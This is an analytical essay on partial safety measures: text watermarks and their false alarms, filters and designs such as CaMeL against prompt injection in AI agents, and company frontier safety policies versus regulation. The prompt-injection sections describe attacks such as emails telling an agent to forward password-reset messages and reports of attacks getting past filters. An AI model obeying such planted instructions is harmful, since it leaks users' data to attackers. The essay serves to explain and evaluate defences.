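Later research supports OpenAI's concern about false alarms. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven text watermarks with 1,000 keys each and found that many keys wrongly flag text more often than the designers promise.

Most of these watermarks come with a stated false-alarm rate that is correct on average over all the keys a company might draw, but the company draws one key and uses it for everything. Dao and colleagues give the example of a watermark for which nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the rest flag 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a company that draws one of the bad keys will wrongly flag ten times that share. In their tests of the green-list scheme at a stated rate of 1%, about a tenth of keys had a false-alarm rate above 1.5% on ordinary web text. A key is bad when its green lists happen to contain many common pairs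 of words.

Google's detector has a different problem. Its designers set the threshold by running it on samples of unwatermarked text, which works only if later texts resemble the samples. When Dao and colleagues set the threshold on web text and ran the detector on computer code, it wrongly flagged more than a third of the code on average. They could not confirm that Google uses this version in practice, and they had to rebuild OpenAI's detector from its technical report.

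They recommend demanding much stronger evidence before flagging anything. If the average false-alarm rate over all keys is 0.0025%, at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because any more would push the average higher. The chance of drawing one of those bad keys and the chance of a false alarm from a good key then total at most 1%. With this stricter threshold, the green-list detector still caught 99.3% of 1,000-token passages, down from 99.8%, but detection fell more for short passages. The remedy doesn't work for Google's detector, which has no theoretical false-alarm rate.

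A detector can do a lot of harm even if it wrongly flags only 1% of essays written without AI. If 100 of 1,000 students use ChatGPT for their essays and the detector catches 95% of them, a teacher who trusts it will accuse 95 students correctly and 9 wrongly. If those 100 students edit their essays enough to cut detection to 17%, the teacher will accuse 17 correctly and still accuse 9 wrongly, so more than a third of the accusations will be false.

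Without a watermark, teachers who want to check essays have to use software that guesses from writing style. OpenAI withdrew its own program of this kind in 2023 because it was inaccurate. Dao and colleagues cite a finding that earlier programs flagged essays by non-native English writers far more often than essays by native ones. These programs also flagged non-native writers who hadn't used ChatGPT, whereas a watermark would mostly expose those who had. So holding back the watermark may not have spared non-native writers much suspicion.

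### Google goes ahead

Google put a watermark with similar weaknesses, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini models. The model draws several candidates for the next token, and each gets a score based on a secret key. The candidates are paired off over several rounds, the higher scorer in each pair advances, and the last one left becomes the next token. Marked text therefore contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

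Some users object that a watermark will sometimes make a model choose a less precise word. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* calls this the foundational criticism of text watermarking. Dathathri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Google had tested for this effect with about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Users rated the two kinds about equally well. The ratings can't show whether people would use Gemini less if they knew that it watermarked text and a rival did not. OpenAI had asked that question about ChatGPT in its survey.

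Google also published its code for other developers to use, according to InfoQ (2026), and Anthropic has adapted SynthID-Text for Claude. Google went ahead with its watermark even though the technical criticism in OpenAI's statement applied to it too.

### The law accepts imperfect marks

The European Union began enforcing the transparency duties in its AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules*. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output, including text, so that machines can recognize it. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared existing methods with these four standards and found none that met them all. Without the qualification, critics could have argued that compliance was impossible.

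The European Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 to help companies meet the duty, and guidelines followed on 20 July. According to ArentFox Schiff, the code calls for marks on text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of passages of that length even on a favourable subject, so the code evidently doesn't require near-perfect detection.

Companies combine several kinds of mark to make up for the weaknesses of each. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes watermarks in text and, in files, digitally signed labels that record where the file came from. These apply worldwide to Claude models launched since 2 August, while older models have a transition period. OpenAI takes a similar approach to images. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a signed label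 carries more information than a watermark but can be lost in a screenshot, which a watermark often survives. Combining marks helps much less with text, because anyone who copies a paragraph out of a file leaves the label behind and keeps only the watermark.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires less than the European rules and does not cover text. It requires large AI providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting the marks. A 2025 amendment postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026, the day the European duty also starts.

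On 5 October 2026, OpenAI changed course and announced text watermarking "in response to the EU AI Act" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, would begin watermarking text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers anywhere who build on its models can switch the watermark on, but OpenAI said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". Only approved researchers and expert organizations can use the detector, because OpenAI worries about missed watermarks and false alarms. The European rollout was still under way when Timewell (2026) checked in early November.

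The law has therefore largely settled whether companies in Europe should mark text, but not what anyone may conclude from a mark. Dao and colleagues advise caution wherever a false alarm could do serious damage. Brookings, a research institute, likewise expects watermarks to be of little use when the stakes are high, and thinks a realistic aim is to identify most of the output of popular models. OpenAI avoids false accusations by keeping its detector away from teachers, but this also rules out the use many people had in mind.

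### A reason or an excuse

Ease of removal alone probably didn't make OpenAI hold back its text watermark. In early 2024 the company began attaching signed labels to images from DALL·E 3, and it admitted in the blog post announcing them that people could remove them. OpenAI could fairly argue that the cases differ, because a signed label never raises a false alarm and fake pictures seemed more dangerous than fake essays. But it didn't require the image labels to withstand determined attempts to remove them.

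False alarms and stigma are better reasons not to watermark text, but how much they matter depends on who can use the detector. OpenAI could have dealt with both in 2024 as it does now, by watermarking text and letting only approved researchers check it. That would have made the watermark much less useful, so the company might reasonably have thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

Nearly 30% of the users surveyed had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text and a rival did not, which gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to wait. The EU's law reduced the risk of losing users by requiring rivals to do the same. OpenAI adopted a watermark even though the technical objection was as true in October 2026 as it had been two years earlier. In 2026 the software engineer Sean Goedecke was still arguing that people could "trivially" remove text watermarks, and OpenAI's own tests showed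 how much editing weakened its new one.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI's decision in 2024 was about money. A company that sincerely thought watermarks were useless would also adopt them only where the law required it. But OpenAI's treatment of images and the survey it left out of its statement suggest that the technical criticism mostly gave it a respectable reason for a choice that also suited its business. Twitter had used security experts' criticism of text-message codes in much the same way. Unlike Twitter, though, OpenAI was raising its own objections, and it knew more about the watermark than any outside critic, so those objections may have had a real influence on its decision.

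The European rollout could at least show whether watermarking drives customers away. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, TechRadar quoted a prediction that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". OpenAI now watermarks text by default only in the EU, so it could compare changes in ChatGPT use there and elsewhere. If EU use doesn't fall by comparison, the danger is probably smaller than the survey suggested, at least in a market where rivals have to mark their text too.

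## Filters against hidden instructions to AI agents

Critics of filters that protect AI agents have better technical grounds for dismissing them than critics of login codes or watermarks do. A single successful attack on an agent may be enough to steal everything it can reach, whereas a text watermark that some students remove is still useful because it catches the others.

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as read email, open web pages or run programs. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward password-reset emails to a stranger. The agent may follow that instruction. It receives the user's request and the emails as one sequence of tokens, and nobody knows how to make a language model reliably follow instructions in one part of that sequence and ignore them in another. Willison describes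 experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell which suggest that models infer a passage's source partly from its style, and not only from the markers that developers put around it.

This attack is called prompt injection. Willison (2025) says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text typed by a visitor as part of a database command.

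A filter against prompt injection is usually a second AI model. Some filters check text before the agent reads it and block anything that looks like an attack. Others check what the agent is about to do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto mode reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or seem to come from hostile text. Developers also train the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions. Filters and training both make attacks less likely to work but don't rule them out, which is why critics object to both.

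### Why 99% can be a failing grade

Willison has argued since September 2022 that more AI can't solve prompt injection. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he says a filter that detects 99% of attacks in a test would be useless, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Companies that sell "guardrail" products often advertise 95% detection, which he also considers too low.

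Willison dismisses filters, but he holds them to a standard that has been met for another attack, SQL injection. Programmers can stop it by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately. When someone objected that no security fix is guaranteed to work, he replied in June 2025 that this one is, provided programmers apply it correctly, and that correcting a mistake restores full protection. The weakness in the comparison is that current language models can't keep commands apart from other text as databases can, so no equivalent fix is available for the model itself.

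The damage that a 1% failure rate does depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has the same chance f of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When f is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 300 has a 95% chance. Each attempt may take no more effort than sending an email.

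Text-message login codes also let some attacks through, yet they stopped 96% of bulk phishing at Google. Most attackers who encounter these codes are trying stolen passwords on many accounts, and they move on to an easier account when one asks for a code. Adaptive attackers instead keep changing an attack until it works. AI agents are good targets for them because an attacker can often practise in private on the same product the victims use. Wording that works once may also work on many other users, whereas a hijacked phone number opens only one person's accounts.

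In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, although most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nobody knows how many real attackers adapt their attacks this way. The security company Check Point detected about five times as many hidden instructions in May 2026 as in March, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). But this count leaves out the attacks that got past the detector, which are the ones Willison worries about.

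Repeated attempts have succeeded less often in tests than the formula predicts. The table compares the success rate the formula predicts for several attempts, based on the rate for a single attempt, with the rate the security firm Gray Swan measured. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others are from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

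| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if attempts are independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The predictions are probably too high because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. An attacker who has failed ten times at a hard task will probably fail the eleventh time. This is only mildly reassuring, since a real attacker can look for an easy one. Even going by the lower measured figures, the success rate for a single attempt can be very misleading. VentureBeat found that only one of the developers it compared published success rates for repeated attempts.

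### Limiting what the agent can do

Willison wants developers to assume that some attacks will get through, and to limit the damage. An agent can leak its user's secrets if it can access private data, read text that a stranger could have written, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak. Willison thinks the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove.

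He also recommends a 2025 paper on design patterns by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. Its six designs follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. In one design, the agent chooses all its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry could corrupt the email's contents but couldn't change its recipient.

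In 2023 Willison proposed a design with two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. The quarantined model has to find the address, and instructions hidden in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The document would then go to the attacker even though the plan hadn't changed.

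Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap. If a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder.
2. When the program needs the address, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which can return an address but can't do anything else.
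3. The software that runs the program labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it. A stranger could have written the email, so the software treats the address taken from it as untrusted too.
4. Before the program uses a tool, the software checks these labels against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the software can refuse or ask the user.

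*CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the system, says that hidden instructions can alter a value such as the address but not the plan, and that the policies are meant to catch altered values. Ordinary code enforces the policies, so an attacker can't get past them with persuasive wording. The guarantee covers only actions and leaks, so a malicious email could still make a summary false.

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, while completing a comparable share of the tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill and colleagues call the reduction in completed tasks "comparatively modest" and rate CaMeL as far more secure than several simpler defences. They also built a version for groups of agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes reported in *Multi-CaMeL Records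 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) that no attack succeeded against this version in one test, and that in another it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than a system that protected each agent separately.

These figures leave out the work of writing and updating the policies, which CaMeL's designers admit is a burden on users. They also worry that people will tire of approval requests and agree to everything. Willison shares this worry and says that after two decades in application security he still has trouble thinking such policies through.

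Anthropic has since measured the problem with 1,053 paid developers, who each worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, it replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. So a restrictive design is much weaker wherever it relies on the user's judgement, and a filter may do better there. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

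### How well filters work in 2026

Filters and training have improved enough to surprise some of their critics. In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant used a standard model, Claude Opus 4.6, with only a few written rules about what it must never do in response to an email. Willison took this as a sign that developers' training was making the attacks much harder. He still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

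Anthropic has published attack success rates for a model with and without safeguards. It tested models working in a web browser against an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic's old safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones cut it to 1.4%. Against Opus 5, released in July 2026, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

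OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, and its published attack success rates are higher. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August 2026 that instructions hidden in material an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of such attacks, so about 2.9% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The companies' tests differ, so these numbers don't show exactly how much their models' resistance differs.

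A defence that blocks every attack in a test may still let some through later. When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. The true success rate could therefore still be about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 170 attempts.

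Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans on 14 August. Within two weeks Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported an attack on it that he said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt, so the partial measure itself did harm. One reader pointed out that this wasn't strictly prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed a hidden instruction. Trajectory Labs' result may therefore still be right about the attacks it covered, but the distinction matters little to users whose computers run an attacker's program.

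Rehberger and Willison recommend running coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. Under the break-even rule, the case for dismissing auto mode depends heavily on the attacker. Suppose a sandbox prevents all the harm. If auto mode blocks 89% of it, each person who upgrades gains 11 percentage points of protection and each dropout loses 89, so a critic needs about eight upgrades per dropout to break even. But if attackers all switch to a method that works 80% of the time, auto mode blocks only 20%, and one upgrade makes up for four dropouts. This is only an illustration, because the 89% and the 80% come from very different tests and sandboxes have flaws too. Developers can also use auto mode inside a sandbox, so they don't have to give up either.

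Schneier thinks that prompt injection can't be prevented in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader argued that the paper Schneier relied on doesn't prove general prevention is impossible, and that a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. If such a model is possible, the full measure Willison wants may one day exist inside the model too.

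### Whether criticism left agents unprotected

Many agents in use are still easy to attack. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 agents in which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a newer test by a security company, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested. But neither source attributes these weaknesses to developers being told that filters were worthless.

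Where the reasons for weak protection are known, they are misunderstanding and complacency rather than criticism of filters. In December 2023 the AI company Writer refused to treat a reported hole in its product as a security issue. Willison thought the company had failed to understand the attack, despite a video demonstration. He says other developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users trick a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, and decide that prompt injection isn't their problem. Rehberger says companies that let an agent act without supervision and suffer no harm come to treat the lack of a disaster as proof of security. Critics of filters try to prevent this kind of false assurance, though Rehberger has no figures to show how common it is.

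The criticism's effect on design is better documented, since CaMeL grew out of Willison's own proposal. Few of the other critics discussed so far made objections that led so directly to a stronger measure. Google was also working on the partial measure at the time. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), published within weeks of CaMeL, describes how Google trained Gemini on a wide range of attacks, so at Google at least, neither approach displaced the other.

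Restrictive designs have also reached ordinary products. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests an attacker could use to steal data, though hidden instructions may still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's security chief said the mode wasn't meant for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful, but was worth it for people at elevated risk. CISA had likewise aimed its advice against text-message codes mainly at attackers' most likely targets. Willison praised Lockdown Mode for not depending on AI, but said its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect users robustly.

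Anthropic limits which web addresses Claude can open in ordinary chats. In July 2026 a researcher showed that an exception to this rule let an attacker extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception. Fixed rules can fail too, but engineers could find and remove the cause of this failure, as Willison had said of SQL injection. They can't do the same for the 1% of attacks that a filter still misses, because those have no single cause.

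Companies that build agents have kept their filters and added restrictions, so they seem rarely to abandon partial protections. It's harder to tell what their customers do. Before auto mode, Claude Code users who were tired of approving every action could turn the checks off altogether, with a setting whose name includes "dangerously". Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative to that setting. A user who reads that auto mode can't be trusted might set up a sandbox, which takes some work, or might go back to running the agent with no checks. Anthropic could count how many people did each after Rehberger's report, but it doesn't seem to have published any figures.

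## Company safety policies and the fear that they replace regulation

The companies that build AI agents mostly decide for themselves how much protection is enough. Since 2023, many of them have published frontier safety policies, which are rules for making these decisions about their most capable models. The policies are a partial measure, because a company can change its own rules and they don't bind its competitors. The full measure is regulation, and some critics fear displacement, in which governments see that companies have policies and pass weaker laws or none.

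### What a frontier safety policy promises

Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It called it a responsible scaling policy, since "scaling" is the industry's word for training larger models with more computing power. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, had worked out the general idea. A developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on without better ones. Such a policy has four main parts:

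1. A capability threshold. One of ARC Evals' examples was a model that could guide most people with a life-sciences degree through developing a bioweapon, making them about as effective as specialists with PhDs and no AI.
2. Tests that show whether a model is close to the threshold.
3. Safeguards that the developer must have ready at each level. Anthropic called its levels ASLs, for AI Safety Levels. At ASL-3, criminals had to be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model, and governments had to be unable to do so without significant expense.
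4. A promised response, which is to stop developing or releasing more capable models if the safeguards aren't ready.

Anthropic left the higher levels undefined at first, but promised to define ASL-4, with its board's approval, before training models beyond ASL-3. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, recommended verifiable risk thresholds.

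### The argument in 2023

In 2023, an open letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year, Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and that companies could write that condition into their policies. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy.

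Hubinger imagined companies publishing policies and governments then turning them into binding law. At first, developers would mainly test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, which he thought they could do reliably. Nobody could yet test reliably whether a model would try, so he wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for that test. If researchers hadn't filled the gap by the time models might be able to take over, companies would have to stop and work on it.

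He started with companies for two reasons. They give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they might accept strict conditions on models that didn't exist yet. Governments also find it easy to act once 80% of an industry has accepted a standard and the other 20% are "charging ahead recklessly".

Siméon Campos replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) that American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy called some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If an unlikely accident happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

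Campos also attacked what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue past its own limits because less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. He observed that every company thinks it is one of the good ones, so every company could use the clause. ARC Evals had offered it as an option, and Anthropic had included a weakened version.

He expected companies to lobby for a weak version of their policies as law, and policymakers to accept it because they couldn't easily tell it from a strong one. This warning was narrower than the fear that governments would do nothing. He wanted companies to rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and to say plainly that governments should not adopt them as law. He recommended ordinary risk management instead, starting from existing international standards, though he admitted that experts in other industries considered those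 standards weak.

Hubinger answered that everyone already agreed the current policies were insufficient. He thought the disagreement was about whether weak rules now would make better rules easier or harder to pass later. He expected AI's growing economic importance to give governments many more chances to legislate. Campos thought there was too little time to keep revising regulations. In the comments under *RSPs are pauses done right*, one reader feared that governments might mistake inadequate policies for adequate ones, which the reader considered much worse than having obviously inadequate policies. Hubinger said he shared that worry.

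Karnofsky (2023) defended company safety policies in *We're not ready*, but also gave the clearest statement of the risk that they replace regulation. He wrote that governments "may refrain from regulation" or may simply write company policies into law. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, and said that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development at once. He supported the policies because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on conditions for a pause.

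Karnofsky thought company policies were unlikely to displace regulation. If the public strongly supported strict rules, he argued, politicians would treat industry standards as a minimum. If it didn't, a standard that included conditional pauses would be better than nothing. This argument depends on the policies not affecting public support. But the fear is that they would displace regulation by reducing that support, so he assumes much of what he needs to show.

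Christiano took a similar position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He thought a very good policy might cut the risk of extinction tenfold, but that even a remaining 1% risk would be too much for private companies to impose. He did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation, and expected them to make effective regulation more likely. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they made regulation harder. One reader replied that the policies created a perception of safety and distracted from efforts to prevent harm. Campaigners for a halt also complained that their job was harder because safety researchers endorsed the policies.

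### How much displacement would do net harm

Company safety policies could displace regulation by leading governments to pass no law or a weaker one. Testing for either effect requires comparing what governments did with what they would have done if companies had published no policies. Even if the policies displace some law, they may still reduce harm overall, because they offer some protection while there is no law.

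Suppose the policies prevent a share p of the harm, a law would prevent a larger share q, and the policies add nothing once there is a law. Without the policies, a law would pass with probability a. The policies lower that probability by x. The expected share of harm prevented is aq without the policies and (a − x)q + (1 − a + x)p with them, so the policies do net harm only when

x > (1 − a) × p/(q − p)

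Weak company policies can do net harm even if they make a law only slightly less likely to pass. In a hypothetical case, a law would prevent half the harm and has a 40% chance of passing. Policies that prevent 10% of the harm would do net harm if they lowered that chance by more than 15 percentage points. For policies that prevent only 2% of the harm, the threshold is 2.5 points.

The same method applies if the policies weaken the law instead. With the first set of numbers, the law still has a 40% chance of passing, and the policies do net harm if the law prevents less than 35% of the harm instead of 50%. Nobody knows the true values for AI, but experiments in other fields show whether a 15-point drop in support for a law is realistic.

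### Green defaults and carbon taxes

Most of these experiments concern climate change. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six on a tax of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide and a much weaker measure. Under the weaker measure, electricity companies would enrol customers in renewable-energy plans unless they opted out. The researchers called this default a "nudge" because it changes what people do without forbidding anything.

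In the first experiments, some participants chose between the tax and no policy. Others could choose the tax, the default, both or neither. Since this second group could choose both, if fewer of them supported the tax, that suggests the default displaced it. In later experiments, everyone considered both measures, but some decided on the default first.

| Participants | Support for the tax alone, or when it came first | Support for the tax when the default was also available, or came first |
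|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online participants, repeating the first test | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online participants, told more about the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online participants, also told about the costs | 45% | 26% |
| 409 online participants, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| 321 public-policy graduates, order varied | 76% | 59% |
| 379 online participants, order varied | 70% | 60% |

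Support fell in all seven comparisons, though three of the drops were small enough that they could have been chance. A default for retirement savings had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to approve two policies. Putting the tax first did not reduce support for the default either. The policy graduates came from a larger group of 641, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced public policy, so the effect also appeared among people with policy experience.

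In the final experiment, the researchers told some participants that the default would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. This raised support for the tax from 60% to 72%, about the same as when the tax came first. Support for the default was 79%, compared with 82% among people who had not heard about its limits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stating the default's limits kept it from displacing support for the tax, and most people still supported the default.

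This experiment is better evidence than the Malaysian focus groups on hand-washing, because the researchers randomly assigned people to hear about the limits. It also shows what company policies would need to say to avoid displacing law. But participants only imagined themselves as policymakers. Their choices had no consequences for them, and nobody checked whether they voted or campaigned differently afterwards.

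### Why other experiments found little displacement

Many of the experiments that found little displacement asked about people's own behaviour, not about a competing policy. These experiments came after a Japanese study in which people who had ticked off their energy-saving habits on a list became less willing to support a higher carbon tax. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, people who had recycled something that week also seemed less supportive, though the difference was not statistically significant.

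Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) repeated the test on Americans in *Moderating spillover*. Their first study had 3,182 participants. Some ticked off their habits on a list of 13, some also wrote about how those habits related to their values, and the rest did neither. Everyone then rated a carbon tax. Half read that it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and the other half read that polluting industries would pay.

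The list reduced support for the tax slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations, when consumers would pay it. It had no clear effect when industry would pay, or when people had also written about their values. A second study tested only the consumer version of the tax, with 1,599 people. Support was 50% among people who did neither task, 45% among those who only ticked the list, and 57% among those who also answered questions about their values, identity and views on society. The drop from 50% to 45% could have been chance. In the two studies combined, the list alone lowered support by about 0.12 standard deviations.

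*Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, from the Institute for Public Relations, summarizes three further American surveys. They found that reminding people of their past climate actions did not make them less willing to act collectively. The reminders increased support for a carbon tax on companies and did not change support for one on individuals. Anthropocene Magazine's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause* (2026) covers a study that followed the same people for four years. Those who did more for the climate personally also supported more climate policy. But when someone's personal efforts increased in one year, their support for policy was no higher or lower the next. Both the efforts and the support seemed to reflect values the person already had.

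A meta-analysis of 38 studies of such spillovers, with 26,613 participants, found an average effect on behaviour close to zero. However, a newer experiment on green shopping led people to shop greener while reducing their support for climate policy.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people are more likely to drop a full measure when the partial one looks like another way of doing the same job. People who remember switching off the lights know that this doesn't replace a national climate policy, and over 85% of the people in the first study by Sparkman and colleagues said that both lifestyle and policy had to change. A green default is itself a policy, and participants generally rated it at least as effective as the tax. A company's promise to stop dangerous AI development likewise looks very similar to a law that would require it to stop.

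Defenders of company policies can take some comfort from Sparkman and colleagues' result for industry, because AI companies would pay most of the direct costs of AI safety laws. If people resist a policy because they feel they have personally done enough, they have less reason to resist one that somebody else pays for.

### When a whole industry regulates itself

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested something much closer to frontier safety policies in the experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict environmental rules, and then described voluntary steps by companies. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less eager for strict rules, especially when every company in an industry took part.

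Malhotra (2019) gives the example of a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Companies might promise containers with 70% recycled material or only 30%, and all or half of them might join. The number of companies that joined mattered more than how much they promised. The researchers used their results to simulate political contests. Supporters of regulation won 68% of these contests when there was no voluntary programme, 16% when all companies made the 30% promise, and 4% when all made the 70% promise.

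By that measure, a weak promise from a whole industry had most of the effect of a strong one. This is close to what Campos feared, since he expected policymakers to have trouble telling weak AI policies from strong ones. It also complicates Hubinger's plan. He wanted as many companies as possible to publish policies, but he expected governments to act because a reckless minority would refuse, and that reason to act would disappear if every company joined.

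Companies would have borne the cost of the plastic ban, so displacement evidently can happen even when industry pays. But people know roughly what recycled plastic can achieve, and few think packaging could kill everybody. Displacement might be weaker if a danger frightens people more, or stronger if they understand it less.

In the AI version of the displacement argument, talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2025 in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. So attention to one AI problem need not reduce attention to another. But a safety policy, unlike a headline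 about extinction, implies that the problem is under control. No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether learning about frontier safety policies changes how much regulation voters or officials want.

### How the policies entered law

When Hubinger wrote in October 2023, only Anthropic had a policy. At a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no authority could punish a company for breaking its commitments. The agreement is the kind of broad, possibly shallow programme that did so well for companies in Malhotra's simulations.

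Company safety policies did not stop the European Union from legislating. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must write a framework that sets risk levels, tests models against them and describes safeguards, much as frontier safety policies do. They must also give the framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

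Company policies influenced the form of the European code, but they can't have prompted the law. The European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of such models in June 2023, three months before Anthropic published its policy. The European case is therefore good evidence that company policies don't always prevent regulation, but only weak evidence that they cause it.

California first tried a stricter law, SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". He rejected a partial measure because it left some of the danger untouched, and California went another year without any law of this kind. However,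 much of the AI industry had lobbied against the bill, so his stated reason may not have been decisive.

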